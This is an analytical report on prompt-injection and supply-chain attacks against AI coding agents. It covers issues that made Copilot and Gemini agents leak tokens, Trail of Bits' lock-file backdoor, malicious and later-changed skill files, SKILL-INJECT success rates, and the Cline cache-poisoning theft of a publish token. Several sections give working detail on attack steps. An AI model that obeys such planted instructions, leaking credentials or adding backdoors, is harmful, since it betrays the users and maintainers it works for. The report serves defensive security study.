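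In December GitHub (2025) introduced an optional lockdown mode and turned on content sanitisation by default. According to GitHub, in public repositories lockdown mode shows the agent only issues, comments and other items from people with permission to change the code. This would have kept out the malicious issue, but it would also have kept out bug reports from everyone without that permission, so an agent that sorts incoming reports can't do its job in this mode.

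The filter can also have ordinary bugs. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes how the server stored the result of one user's permission check and reused it for another. A wrong result could let an outsider's text through to the model despite lockdown mode.

### An issue that sent away a token from the user's own computer

In late May 2025 a GitHub researcher tested whether an issue could make Copilot do something harmful in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, without the user confirming anything. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that several attempts succeeded. In each case the user had only asked about an issue.

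The first issue instructed the agent to read a file containing the user's GitHub token and then open a web address containing the token. VS Code normally asked for permission before visiting a site, except for a short list of trusted ones. It checked this list by comparing text patterns instead of parsing the address, so an attacker's site counted as trusted if part of GitHub's domain name appeared later in the address. GPT-4o followed the instructions, and the token went to the researcher's server. VS Code's built-in browser tool could also send data out, because it opened external pages without asking for permission.

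In another test, the agent edited a settings file to replace the command that started an MCP server. VS Code saved each edit before letting users keep or undo it, so the new command ran before the user could respond. The researcher's command opened a calculator, but it could have run any program.

Unlike in the MCP case, these attacks depended on conventional bugs and design mistakes in the harness, which GitHub and the VS Code team could fix. VS Code now asks for the user's approval before the agent opens a new address and no longer lets the agent edit files outside the open project.

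The fixes don't make models less likely to follow instructions in an issue. The researcher also misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with text in tool results. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but "even it can be reliably tricked". The post gives no success rates, but it reports that models often ignored plain instructions until the researcher used jailbreaking techniques, such as adding an obviously true condition to the instruction.

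### A backdoor in the code instead of a stolen secret

In August 2025 Trail of Bits used an issue to make Copilot's coding agent add a backdoor to a program. The agent runs on GitHub's machines. When a maintainer assigns it an issue, it writes the code and opens a pull request for a person to review. Trail of Bits built a small web application as the target and played both the attacker and the maintainer.

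The visible part of the issue asked for Spanish and French versions of the site. The hidden part contained a forged conversation in which a user gave extra requirements and the assistant agreed to them. Trail of Bits had first filed an issue asking the agent to write its context to a file. The file showed that the issue's title and description arrived between simple text markers, which the agent could not distinguish from markers an attacker typed. The forged conversation exploited this, and Trail of Bits included the assistant's agreement to make the agent less likely to refuse later.

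The forged requirements told the agent to install a translation package and to run a supposed security script without mentioning it. The agent's firewall allowed only listed sites, but the list included GitHub's own file-hosting address, where Trail of Bits had put the script. The script changed one web address in the project's lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages a program uses. The new address led to an altered copy of a legitimate package.

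Trail of Bits chose the lock file because it thinks programmers rarely review such files closely. A request for translations gave the agent a plausible reason to change the file. After accepting the pull request, Trail of Bits could run commands on the application's server by sending them to the application.

The agent ran a command, edited the project and proposed the result, all within its permissions and without taking any secret. The lethal trifecta does not cover this kind of harm. The attacker's outbound channel was the pull request, the agent's normal output.

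The demonstration, whose issue and pull request are public, shows that the agent could produce the backdoor, but not how often it would comply or whether an independent reviewer would miss the changed line. An attacker would also need a maintainer to choose this issue for the agent, so Trail of Bits made the visible request reasonable and useful.

In his account of GitHub's rules, published on 25 November, Zhade covers the same weaknesses but doesn't mention Trail of Bits, so the account doesn't show which measures were a response to its work. He writes that GitHub shows users which files supply the agent's context and tries to remove text hidden by Unicode characters or HTML tags. Only people with write access can assign an issue to the agent, and it reads comments only from them. The agent can still read the body of an issue that a stranger filed if a maintainer assigns it.

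He also describes measures that limit the damage. The agent doesn't automatically receive the secrets that the project's workflows use, it can't commit directly to the main version of the code, and its pull requests don't start workflows until a person approves them. Human review was already required in Trail of Bits' scenario, where the attack depended on a careless reviewer.

According to GitHub, by 2026 the agent also checked its code for security problems and compared new dependencies with a database of known malware. The malware comparison might still miss an altered copy of a reputable package if nobody has reported that copy yet.

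### PromptPwnd: filing the issue starts the agent

In the attacks on VS Code and through GitHub's MCP server, a user had to ask about an issue, and in Trail of Bits' demonstration a maintainer had to assign one. An agent that sorts new issues automatically needs neither step. In December 2025, Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described how an outsider could extract credentials from such a workflow just by filing an issue. Daelman works for Aikido, which sells tools for finding this kind of flaw.

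His main example was the Gemini CLI repository. When someone filed an issue, a workflow inserted the issue's title and body into a prompt and asked a Gemini model to sort it. The workflow stored the title and body in environment variables, which a shell treats as plain values. This guarded against an older attack, in which a workflow pastes an issue title directly into a shell script and a command in the title can run. It didn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still received the text as part of its prompt.

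The agent had a key for Google's model service, a Google Cloud access token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only commands that print text or that view, edit or comment on issues. Daelman's issue began with a complaint about a login button, followed by instructions to replace the issue's text with the model key and the GitHub token. The agent did so, and the credentials appeared in the issue.

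Limiting the agent to a short list of commands didn't prevent the attack, because the list allowed it to edit issues, which is a normal part of sorting them. Edits are public, so the attack needed no connection to an outside server. The model may not have needed to see the keys, since a shell replaces the name of an environment variable with its value when it runs a command.

Daelman worked on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and obtained no real Google tokens. He says that he reported the flaw through Google's vulnerability reward programme and that Google fixed it within four days. Aikido also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but names none of them and acknowledges that only some workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido calls the work the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" of its kind in one part of its post and "one of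 the first verified instances" in another. CyberScoop names Daelman as the source of the claim that the work was the first of its kind.

The products differed most in whether they let strangers start the agent. By default, Claude Code Action and OpenAI's equivalent ran only for people with write access to the repository, but maintainers could remove that restriction. Daelman found that once maintainers removed it from Claude Code Action, an attacker who could start the workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This was true even if the workflow left the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. OpenAI's action had a second protection, so maintainers had to weaken two settings to make it vulnerable.

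In 2026 other researchers reported related weaknesses in the AI vendors' own workflows, under names such as Comment and Control, GitLost and GitInject.

### Which events give outsiders access to secrets

The event that starts a workflow largely determines which credentials its agent can use. A pull request from an outsider usually comes from a fork, the outsider's own copy of the repository. GitHub's *Compromised runners* and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* give these rules:

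| Event | Can an outsider start it? | Credentials available to the job |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Yes, subject to approval rules | A read-only token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target`, from a fork | Yes | A token that can have write permission, and the project's secrets |
| `issues` | Yes, by filing an issue | A token that can have write permission, and the project's secrets |
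| `issue_comment` | Yes, by commenting | A token that can have write permission, and the project's secrets |
| `push`, or `pull_request` from a branch in the same repository | No, this takes write access | A token that can have write permission, and the project's secrets |

These are upper limits, which maintainers can lower in the workflow's settings. The GITHUB_TOKEN covers only the repository that contains the workflow, so it could not have exposed the private repositories in Invariant's demonstration. A maintainer who gives the job a personal access token instead may remove that protection, because some of these tokens cover everything their owner can access.

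GitHub treats the two kinds of pull request event differently because of who controls the workflow file. With `pull_request`, it runs the version of the file in the proposed change, which an outsider may have written, so it withholds secrets. With `pull_request_target`, it runs the version on the project's main branch, which outsiders can't change, so it allows secrets. This is safe as long as the workflow doesn't run code from the pull request. Workflows that do have led to several compromises of widely used software, through an attack developers call a "pwn request".

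GitHub therefore advises maintainers to treat an outsider's code only as data in privileged workflows and never execute it. That distinction is clear for conventional software, but an agent's model may follow instructions in a file that it only inspects, so a maintainer who follows the advice exactly could still be vulnerable.

GitHub has since tightened several of these rules, mainly to stop outsiders' code from running with a project's credentials. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) began blocking common forms of the pwn request in a new version of its standard step for copying code onto a runner. The same month it made shared caches read-only for workflows that outsiders can start. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that such a workflow could previously leave malicious files in a cache for a more privileged workflow to load later. GitHub also plans to block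 `pull_request_target` by default in many public repositories from 2 December 2026.

None of these changes stops a new issue from starting an agent that holds secrets. GitHub (2026) does let organisations restrict which people and events can start workflows, but a project that automatically answers strangers' bug reports has to let those strangers start the agent.

### Attacks that needed no installation

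By December 2025, an attacker no longer had to persuade anyone to install a malicious tool. The victims in these demonstrations used official software from GitHub, Google and Anthropic, and the attacker supplied only an issue. Choosing MCP servers carefully is a precaution against poisoned tool descriptions, but it did not protect against these attacks.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts, demonstration projects or private copies, so their results show that the attacks were possible but not that criminals were using them. In February 2026, an attack on the coding agent Cline began with an issue title and ended with the theft of a real publish token.

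## Skill files that are clean at review and harmful in use (from October 2025)

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 as a way to teach an agent a task in ordinary language. Users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions, whereas an agent that follows instructions in an issue wrongly treats material to work on as an order. The user's safety therefore depends on whether the skill's author is trustworthy.

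*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the skill format as an open standard in December 2025 and that several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

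### What a skill contains and when it loads

Each SKILL.md file begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The skill's folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill for PDF files. Its description tells the agent to use it when the user mentions PDFs, and its instructions tell the agent to extract the text with a script in the same folder.

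These parts reach the agent at different times:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name, location and description of each installed skill into the system prompt.
2. When a task seems to match a description, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md file and reads the full instructions.
3. If the instructions call for a script or another document, the agent runs or opens it.

This keeps the context short, since an agent with fifty skills loads only their descriptions until it needs a skill. It also puts a malicious description in every session, including those that never use the skill. But a script may never enter the context, because an agent can run a program without reading it.

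A skill can also load without anyone choosing to install it. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) explains that Claude Code looks for skills in the organisation's settings, the user's own skills folder, plugins and the current project. A project copied from GitHub can therefore contain its own skills, which load once the developer marks the project as trusted. There can be more skills in subfolders, so a developer who checks only the top level may miss some.

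### Why separating instructions from data does not help

Many defences against prompt injection try to make the model treat outside text as data. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that this fails for skill files because they consist entirely of instructions. A model that correctly identified the source and purpose of every passage would still have a good reason to follow a malicious skill, so the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured isn't the main problem here.

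Earlier kinds of add-on limited what an author could tell the agent to do. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Each plugin declared a fixed set of operations, ran its code on the provider's own servers, and had to pass review before publication. MCP dropped the mandatory review but kept tools with defined parameters. A skill's author can tell the agent to do anything it is able to do, and the specification doesn't require the author to state which files or network addresses the skill needs. Users therefore have no declared limits to compare the skill's behaviour against.

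Approving a skill also gives it broad permissions. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran real ransomware through a skill. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

How much damage a skill can do depends on where it runs. The same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes Anthropic has since added. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that installing a malicious skill "results in complete control over the agent's identity". That is fair for an unrestricted agent but overstates the danger for one in a well-configured sandbox.

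Skills can cause harm in four main ways, and an inspection of the folder is much better at finding some than others:

| Source of the harm | Example | What an inspection of the folder can find |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the package | A program that installs a trojan | The program, if the scanner recognises it |
| Hostile sentences in SKILL.md | A step that uploads the user's GitHub token | The sentences, if the reviewer understands their effect |
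| A link to outside text that later changes | A setup page whose owner rewrites it after the review | The link, but not the future text |
| An instruction that is harmful only in some settings | A step that backs up every document to an outside server | The instruction, but not whether the user's organisation permits it |

### AIR's experiment with a page that changed

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported that it had passed a skill through several scanners and then changed what the skill made agents do, without editing the skill. The Hacker News (2026) gives the sequence:

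1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.
2. The skill contained no setup instructions of its own. It sent the agent to a documentation page at an address that AIR controlled, and the address at first led to Google's genuine documentation.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a collection on GitHub that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are public endorsements from GitHub users. The collection accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share those stars.
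4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page. The new text told the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR.

Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, a large public directory of skills, had all marked the skill as safe. They examined SKILL.md and the files that came with it, which were harmless, but not the page that the agent would later read.

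AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed these claims and that AIR used the write-up to promote a skill marketplace it was launching. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the 26,000 figure, but Sequoia is an investor in AIR.

Some outside evidence suggests that the skill spread widely. The skills.sh directory entry *brand-landingpage* (2026) has the same name and purpose as AIR's skill and is almost certainly for it. The entry shows 27,500 installs and a first appearance on 2 May. This makes AIR's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because one person may account for several installs and an install doesn't prove that an agent later opened the changed page.

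There is better evidence for the method itself. The Hacker News reports that other researchers have demonstrated the same blind spot and that attackers had used the technique for months. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a skill that fetches outside pages is risky because the pages can change after the review.

This resembles a server that changes its tool description after approval, but the usual remedy of pinning with a hash works less well. A harness that pinned AIR's skill this way would have detected no change, because no file in the folder ever changed. It would have needed to pin the linked page too, or prevent the agent from taking instructions from it. Skill authors could instead copy the documentation into the skill, where a reviewer can read it, although the copy would go out of date.

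Many skills have a similar dependency. In one survey of 142,836 skills, 17,822 (about one in eight) referred to untrusted outside instructions. Firmis Labs scanned 40,059 skills and found that 5 percent fetch untrusted content into the agent's context. Both figures measure exposure to this kind of attack. Most of the linked pages may well be ordinary documentation that nobody intends to abuse.

### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

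Claude Code lets a skill's author include shell commands whose output becomes part of the instructions. For example, a skill that summarises a pull request can include a command that fetches the proposed changes, so the model doesn't have to look them up. The harness runs the commands and inserts their output before sending the text to the model.

In May 2026 Datadog Security Labs showed how an attacker could use this feature to steal a token. The researchers started with a skill they found in public use, from Clawsights, a site that ranks people by how much they use Claude Code. The skill told the agent to obtain the user's GitHub token and upload it to the site with a usage report. Datadog calls the skill malicious, though a careless developer might have collected the tokens just to identify users. The site's operator would have gained the same access either way.

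The researchers redirected the upload to their own address and ran the skill in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised the attempt to take the token and refused. They then moved the theft into commands that run before the model receives any text, and used the skill's header to ask Claude Code to approve shell commands without prompting. The model again refused to run the skill, but the harness had already run the commands and uploaded the token.

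Training a model to resist prompt injection can't prevent this attack, because the theft is over before the model makes any decision. Organisations can prevent it with a setting that turns the feature off for skills from users, projects, plugins and added folders. A sandbox that withholds the token or blocks the upload would also work.

In later tests, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 ran the plain version of the skill without identifying the theft. Datadog Security Labs saw this consistently, but it didn't report how many times it ran the test and cautions against treating the result as a general property of the model. It ran the earlier test at the maximum reasoning setting and doesn't specify the setting for the later one. Still, the comparison shows that one version's refusal doesn't guarantee that the next version will refuse. Datadog sells a product that blocks malicious skills, but it published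 enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### How often agents obeyed in SKILL-INJECT

Results from one skill and two models are weak evidence of how agents behave in general. Schmotz and colleagues ran a larger test in early 2026. Three of the four researchers work at research institutes in Tübingen. The fourth, Luca Beurer-Kellner, is at the security company Snyk and had earlier worked on Invariant's demonstrations.

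The researchers took 23 skills for work such as document processing, payments and health care, and wrote 71 instructions to insert into them. Thirty of these would be harmful in any setting. One told the agent to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals, which amounts to a ransomware attack. The other 41, such as an instruction to back up every edited presentation to a particular server, would be acceptable in some settings. The researchers combined the instructions with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases, 76 using the first group of instructions and 126 using the second.

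The models ran in their makers' own harnesses, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the researchers checked both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the inserted instruction. MCPTox, by comparison, recorded only the tool calls that models proposed. For plainly harmful instructions, the attack success rates were:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success when the instruction appeared in five different places |
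|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions, so the difference between them only roughly measures what repeated attempts add. The paper also bases the first column on 82 injections but counts 76 cases of this kind elsewhere. The differences between models are too large for these details to explain, and they don't follow model size. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied almost half the time.

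Instructions that depended on the setting succeeded more often, at rates from 41 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are harder to interpret, because an agent that follows an installed skill's instruction to back up a file may be doing what the user wants. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a policy in the system prompt that either permitted or forbade the action.

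For three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and a small GPT-5.1 model), the agent carried out the instruction an average of 46.8 percent of the time without a policy and 26.1 percent when the policy forbade it. When the policy explicitly permitted the action, the rate was only 43.1 percent, so the agents left out an authorised step in more than half of cases. Some of these omissions may have been ordinary failures to finish the job. Even so, the gap between permitted and forbidden actions is small for a rule stated in plain words.

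When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, the average attack success rate for the same three models rose from 26.1 to 43.7 percent, even when the policy forbade the action. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the harmful step look like part of the skill's normal behaviour before the model considers the warning. Reviewers should therefore read descriptions with particular care, although they are usually the shortest part of a skill.

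Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful action was in a script rather than in written instructions. The success rate rose from 53.8 to 71.8 percent for actions whose harm depended on the setting, and from 53.7 to 62.8 percent for plainly harmful ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, though Datadog's test suggests they sometimes do worse. The researchers also used fairly simple instructions and didn't tailor them to each model. They expect that a real attacker who tailored them could reach much higher rates.

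### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Attackers began publishing malicious skills within a few months of the format's release. Much of this activity has been ordinary malware distributed as skills, and prompt injection has played a smaller or less certain part.

The first large campaign appeared on ClawHub, a skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, so it can access much the same files and credentials as a coding agent. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* research, which audited 3,984 skills, found that publishing on ClawHub took only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub required no signature or security review.

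Koi, the company that found the malicious postmark-mcp package, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports that Koi traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 to 8 percent. Li and colleagues give a higher total of at least 1,184 skills for the February campaign.

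Researchers describe these skills differently. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports skills that installed malware on users' machines, with cryptocurrency traders among the targets. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, discussing the same research, stresses that many also used prompt injection to take over the agent. One skill can do both, since its setup instructions may get an agent to run a program that then runs without the model. That program is ordinary malware, which antivirus software has some chance of catching.

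*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes skills that did more than install a program. One of the five techniques VirusTotal saw in use changed how the agent would behave the next time it started. The agent may therefore still follow the attacker's instructions after the user deletes the skill's folder.

In the summer of 2026, attackers applied delayed changes to whole skills. Zenity Labs, another security company's research team, found copies of real skills on skills.sh under names that users could easily mistake for the originals. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers added malicious code only later. According to Li and colleagues, the campaign ran throughout July and stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' computers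 and from machines that run automated jobs.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* includes Zenity's caution that this is the number of downloads, not victims. TechRadar's description suggests ordinary malware with delayed delivery, while The Next Web describes the agents as the thieves, so the role of prompt injection is unclear. In either case, a reviewer who judged the early version to be clean would have been correct.

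By October 2026 VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Its follow-up, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), covers skills whose dangerous part is the text meant for the agent, which is prompt injection in the strict sense. The submitted skills aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common this kind of prompt injection is in the marketplaces.

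TrojanPony, which AIR reported on 26 November 2026, is the clearest case of ordinary malware, because the attacker didn't need to persuade a model of anything. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* explains that the attacker copied nine popular skills, kept their normal functions and added a hidden Windows program. Depending on the copy, the program started when the user installed the skill or whenever the agent used it. It then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which could download further components to steal credentials.

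AIR counted 487 public GitHub repositories that contained the malicious files. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that this is not a count of infected computers or affected people. Of these repositories, 413 were copies of fake skills or tools, 50 came from a fake version of a video game, and 20 were connected with compromised developer accounts. The attacker's own skills had 2,482 GitHub stars, most of which AIR believes the attacker bought.

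One of the fake skills was listed on skills.sh with passes from three scanners, made by Gen, Socket and Snyk. AIR saw it still listed there on 29 November, three days after publishing its findings. AIR sells a competing way to vet skills, so it has an interest in showing that these scanners fail. But anyone could have checked the fake skill and its three passes on the public page.

### What a scan can establish

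Scanners are still useful, because many malicious skills are crude. VirusTotal (2026) uses a Gemini model to read SKILL.md and any scripts or other files it references. The model summarises what the skill actually does, such as whether it downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data or tries to push the agent into unsafe behaviour. This can catch malicious code and also hostile sentences, which a conventional malware scanner may ignore.

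Schmotz and colleagues tested language models as reviewers and found some support for this approach. The models recommended between 88 and 99 percent of unaltered skills and far fewer of those with inserted instructions. But many of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions a policy had explicitly authorised, so a company that relied on such a reviewer would lose some legitimate skills.

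Firmis Labs had the same difficulty with security tools, which triggered its detection rules unusually often. Skills that audit SSH keys and skills that steal them both have to read the keys. A scanner can report that a skill reads the keys, but the user has to decide whether that fits the job.

This is also why published counts of dangerous skills vary so much. Li and colleagues cite a study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of 42,447 skills, and Firmis Labs reports security flaws in about 17 percent (6,943) of the 40,059 it scanned. A vulnerability can be an honest author's mistake. Koi's counts for ClawHub are lower because it looked for skills made to do harm.

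A passing result covers only the files the scanner examined, as they were at the time. In Zenity's case the files changed later, and in AIR's experiment the linked page changed. The way a skill is used can also change, for example when an employee who used a backup skill for public presentations starts using it for confidential ones. Scanning every update would help with changed files, but it would miss a changed page unless the scanner also followed the link, and it can't identify which documents are confidential.

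Attackers can also run public scanners before they publish. In June 2026 Trail of Bits got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, it concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while the scanner checks only the finished package. A pass from three scanners is weaker evidence than three independent checks would normally provide, because the attacker may have tested the skill against all of them.

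Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace protects only people who haven't yet installed it. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had found, but TechRadar notes that users still had to delete their own copies. In the TrojanPony case, deleting the skill leaves the trojan in place, because it is a separate program that starts again with the computer. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* passes on AIR's advice that anyone who ran an infected copy should reinstall the computer, then change all important passwords and access tokens from a clean device.

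## From an issue title to a stolen publish token: the Cline case (February 2026)

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publish token to release an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline on npm. Eight days earlier, in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) had explained how anyone with a GitHub account could obtain that token by filing an issue. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Saoud Rizwan (2026) confirms the flaw and gives it as the cause. But Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw, and nobody has published direct evidence of how the thief took the token.

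### A triage agent that anyone could start

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source project, added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded to new issues through Anthropic's Claude Code Action. By default, only people with write access can trigger the action. The maintainers removed this restriction, so any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The PromptPwnd research had warned about this configuration the same month.

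The maintainers' prompt template inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The maintainers had also allowed the agent to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, which was far more access than it needed to answer bug reports.

Khan wrote a title that mentioned a tool error and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. GitHub makes a fork's contents reachable through the original project's address, so the package seemed to come from Cline's own repository but actually came from a fork. A package can include a script that npm runs automatically during installation, so the agent started Khan's program without reading it.

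He tested this on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The same model usually didn't carry out the plainly harmful instructions in SKILL-INJECT, but many of those involved obvious damage, whereas installing a package is routine work for a coding agent.

At this point an attacker would have controlled a temporary machine and held a key to Anthropic's model service. The job's GITHUB_TOKEN could read the repository and change issues, but not the code. Cline's publish tokens were in a different job.

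### How the triage job could affect a release

Most software depends on packages that other people wrote, and downloading them for every build is slow. GitHub Actions offers a cache, where one job can store files for later jobs to reuse. Each entry has a key, usually computed from the project's list of required packages. If the list hasn't changed, the next job computes the same key and gets the stored copy.

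In cache poisoning, an attacker stores altered files under a key that a more privileged job will request. That job restores and runs the files as if they were its own.

Cline's triage job could write to the cache because GitHub, by default, let every workflow running on a project's main branch do so, even if the workflow never mentioned caching. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, which analyses a similar attack on the TanStack project, explains that GitHub's permission settings did not cover the cache, so a job whose token was restricted to read-only access could still write to it. A maintainer who reviewed the triage job's permissions would have had little reason to connect the job with releases.

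Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries disappeared, then store altered ones under the same keys. GitHub made these deletions only once a day until November 2025, when it began making them immediately. This let an attacker complete the replacement within one job.

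Another workflow published a preview version of Cline every night. The workflow restored packages from the cache and had access to the maintainers' publish tokens, so altered files from the cache could run in the same job and copy the tokens.

Isbarov and colleagues identify two settings that determine whether an injection can reach a credential: whether the checkout step leaves a token on disk, and which commands the agent may run. The shared cache is another route to a credential, and a maintainer can't find it by examining the agent's workflow alone.

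### Preview tokens that could publish normal releases

Cline's normal release workflow didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the tokens in the nightly workflow could also publish normal releases.

Cline distributed its editor extension through Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and through OpenVSX, an alternative marketplace. Both tie a publish token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. Cline published its preview and normal extensions under the same identity, so a token for one also worked for the other. The extension had about 5 million installs, and many editors update extensions automatically.

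npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released the preview and normal versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Khan recommended a separate package and a separate publisher account for previews, so that a stolen preview token couldn't affect most users.

Cline told Khan that the exposure had been reduced because its normal releases also required a maintainer's approval. That approval was part of Cline's own release process, so someone with the token could skip it by publishing directly to npm.

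### A fix that left the token valid

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and got no substantive answer for more than five weeks. The main events, taken from his account, Cline's and a later investigation by Michael Bargury, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| 28 January | An unknown account files an issue with a hostile title |
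| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests cache poisoning |
| 9 February | After three more messages, Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still work |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all the old tokens |
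| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and soon afterwards marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

A registry accepts a publish token until it expires or someone deletes it, even if the owner has created a replacement. Cline replaced its two marketplace tokens correctly, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

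Cline checked its work by looking at npm's token page for its organisation. The page listed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear in that view. Rizwan doesn't explain why. The token may have belonged to a user account, since the registry's records show that an account called clinebotorg published version 2.3.0.

On 11 February, Cline relied partly on an audit, which correctly found that every version published up to then was legitimate. But an audit of past releases can't reveal a stolen token that nobody has used yet. It would have been more reliable to try the old token and see whether npm rejected it, and Cline now requires that credentials be tested directly.

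### What version 2.3.0 did

The thief changed the version number and added an installation script. When a user installed Cline, the script also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant described earlier. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the entry for the incident in a public vulnerability database, records no other change, and the Cline program itself was identical to the previous release.

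The altered version was available for about eight hours. Sai Likhith (2026) estimates in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells tools for detecting such releases, but an independent figure makes the estimate plausible. Henrik Plate (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the package had 418,545 downloads in the month up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. As with postmark-mcp, the download count may overstate the number of people affected, though The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small increase in OpenClaw installations.

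The two security companies disagree about how dangerous the OpenClaw installation was. Likhith calls OpenClaw an "exceptionally high-value implant" because it has wide access to a computer and can run permanently in the background. Plate, of Endor Labs, rates the impact as low because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Plate's assessment fits the script better, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script fetched the latest version, which had presumably fixed it.

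The vulnerability database rates the incident's severity "LOW". That is reasonable for the harm done to users, but not for the access the thief had. The same script could have run any command with the user's permissions, including one that copied SSH keys.

### What the researcher showed and what the thief did

Khan demonstrated only the first step, getting the agent to run his code, on his own copy of the project. He had used the cache technique successfully elsewhere and could see from Cline's configuration that it should work on Cline too. He doesn't report poisoning Cline's cache or taking its tokens.

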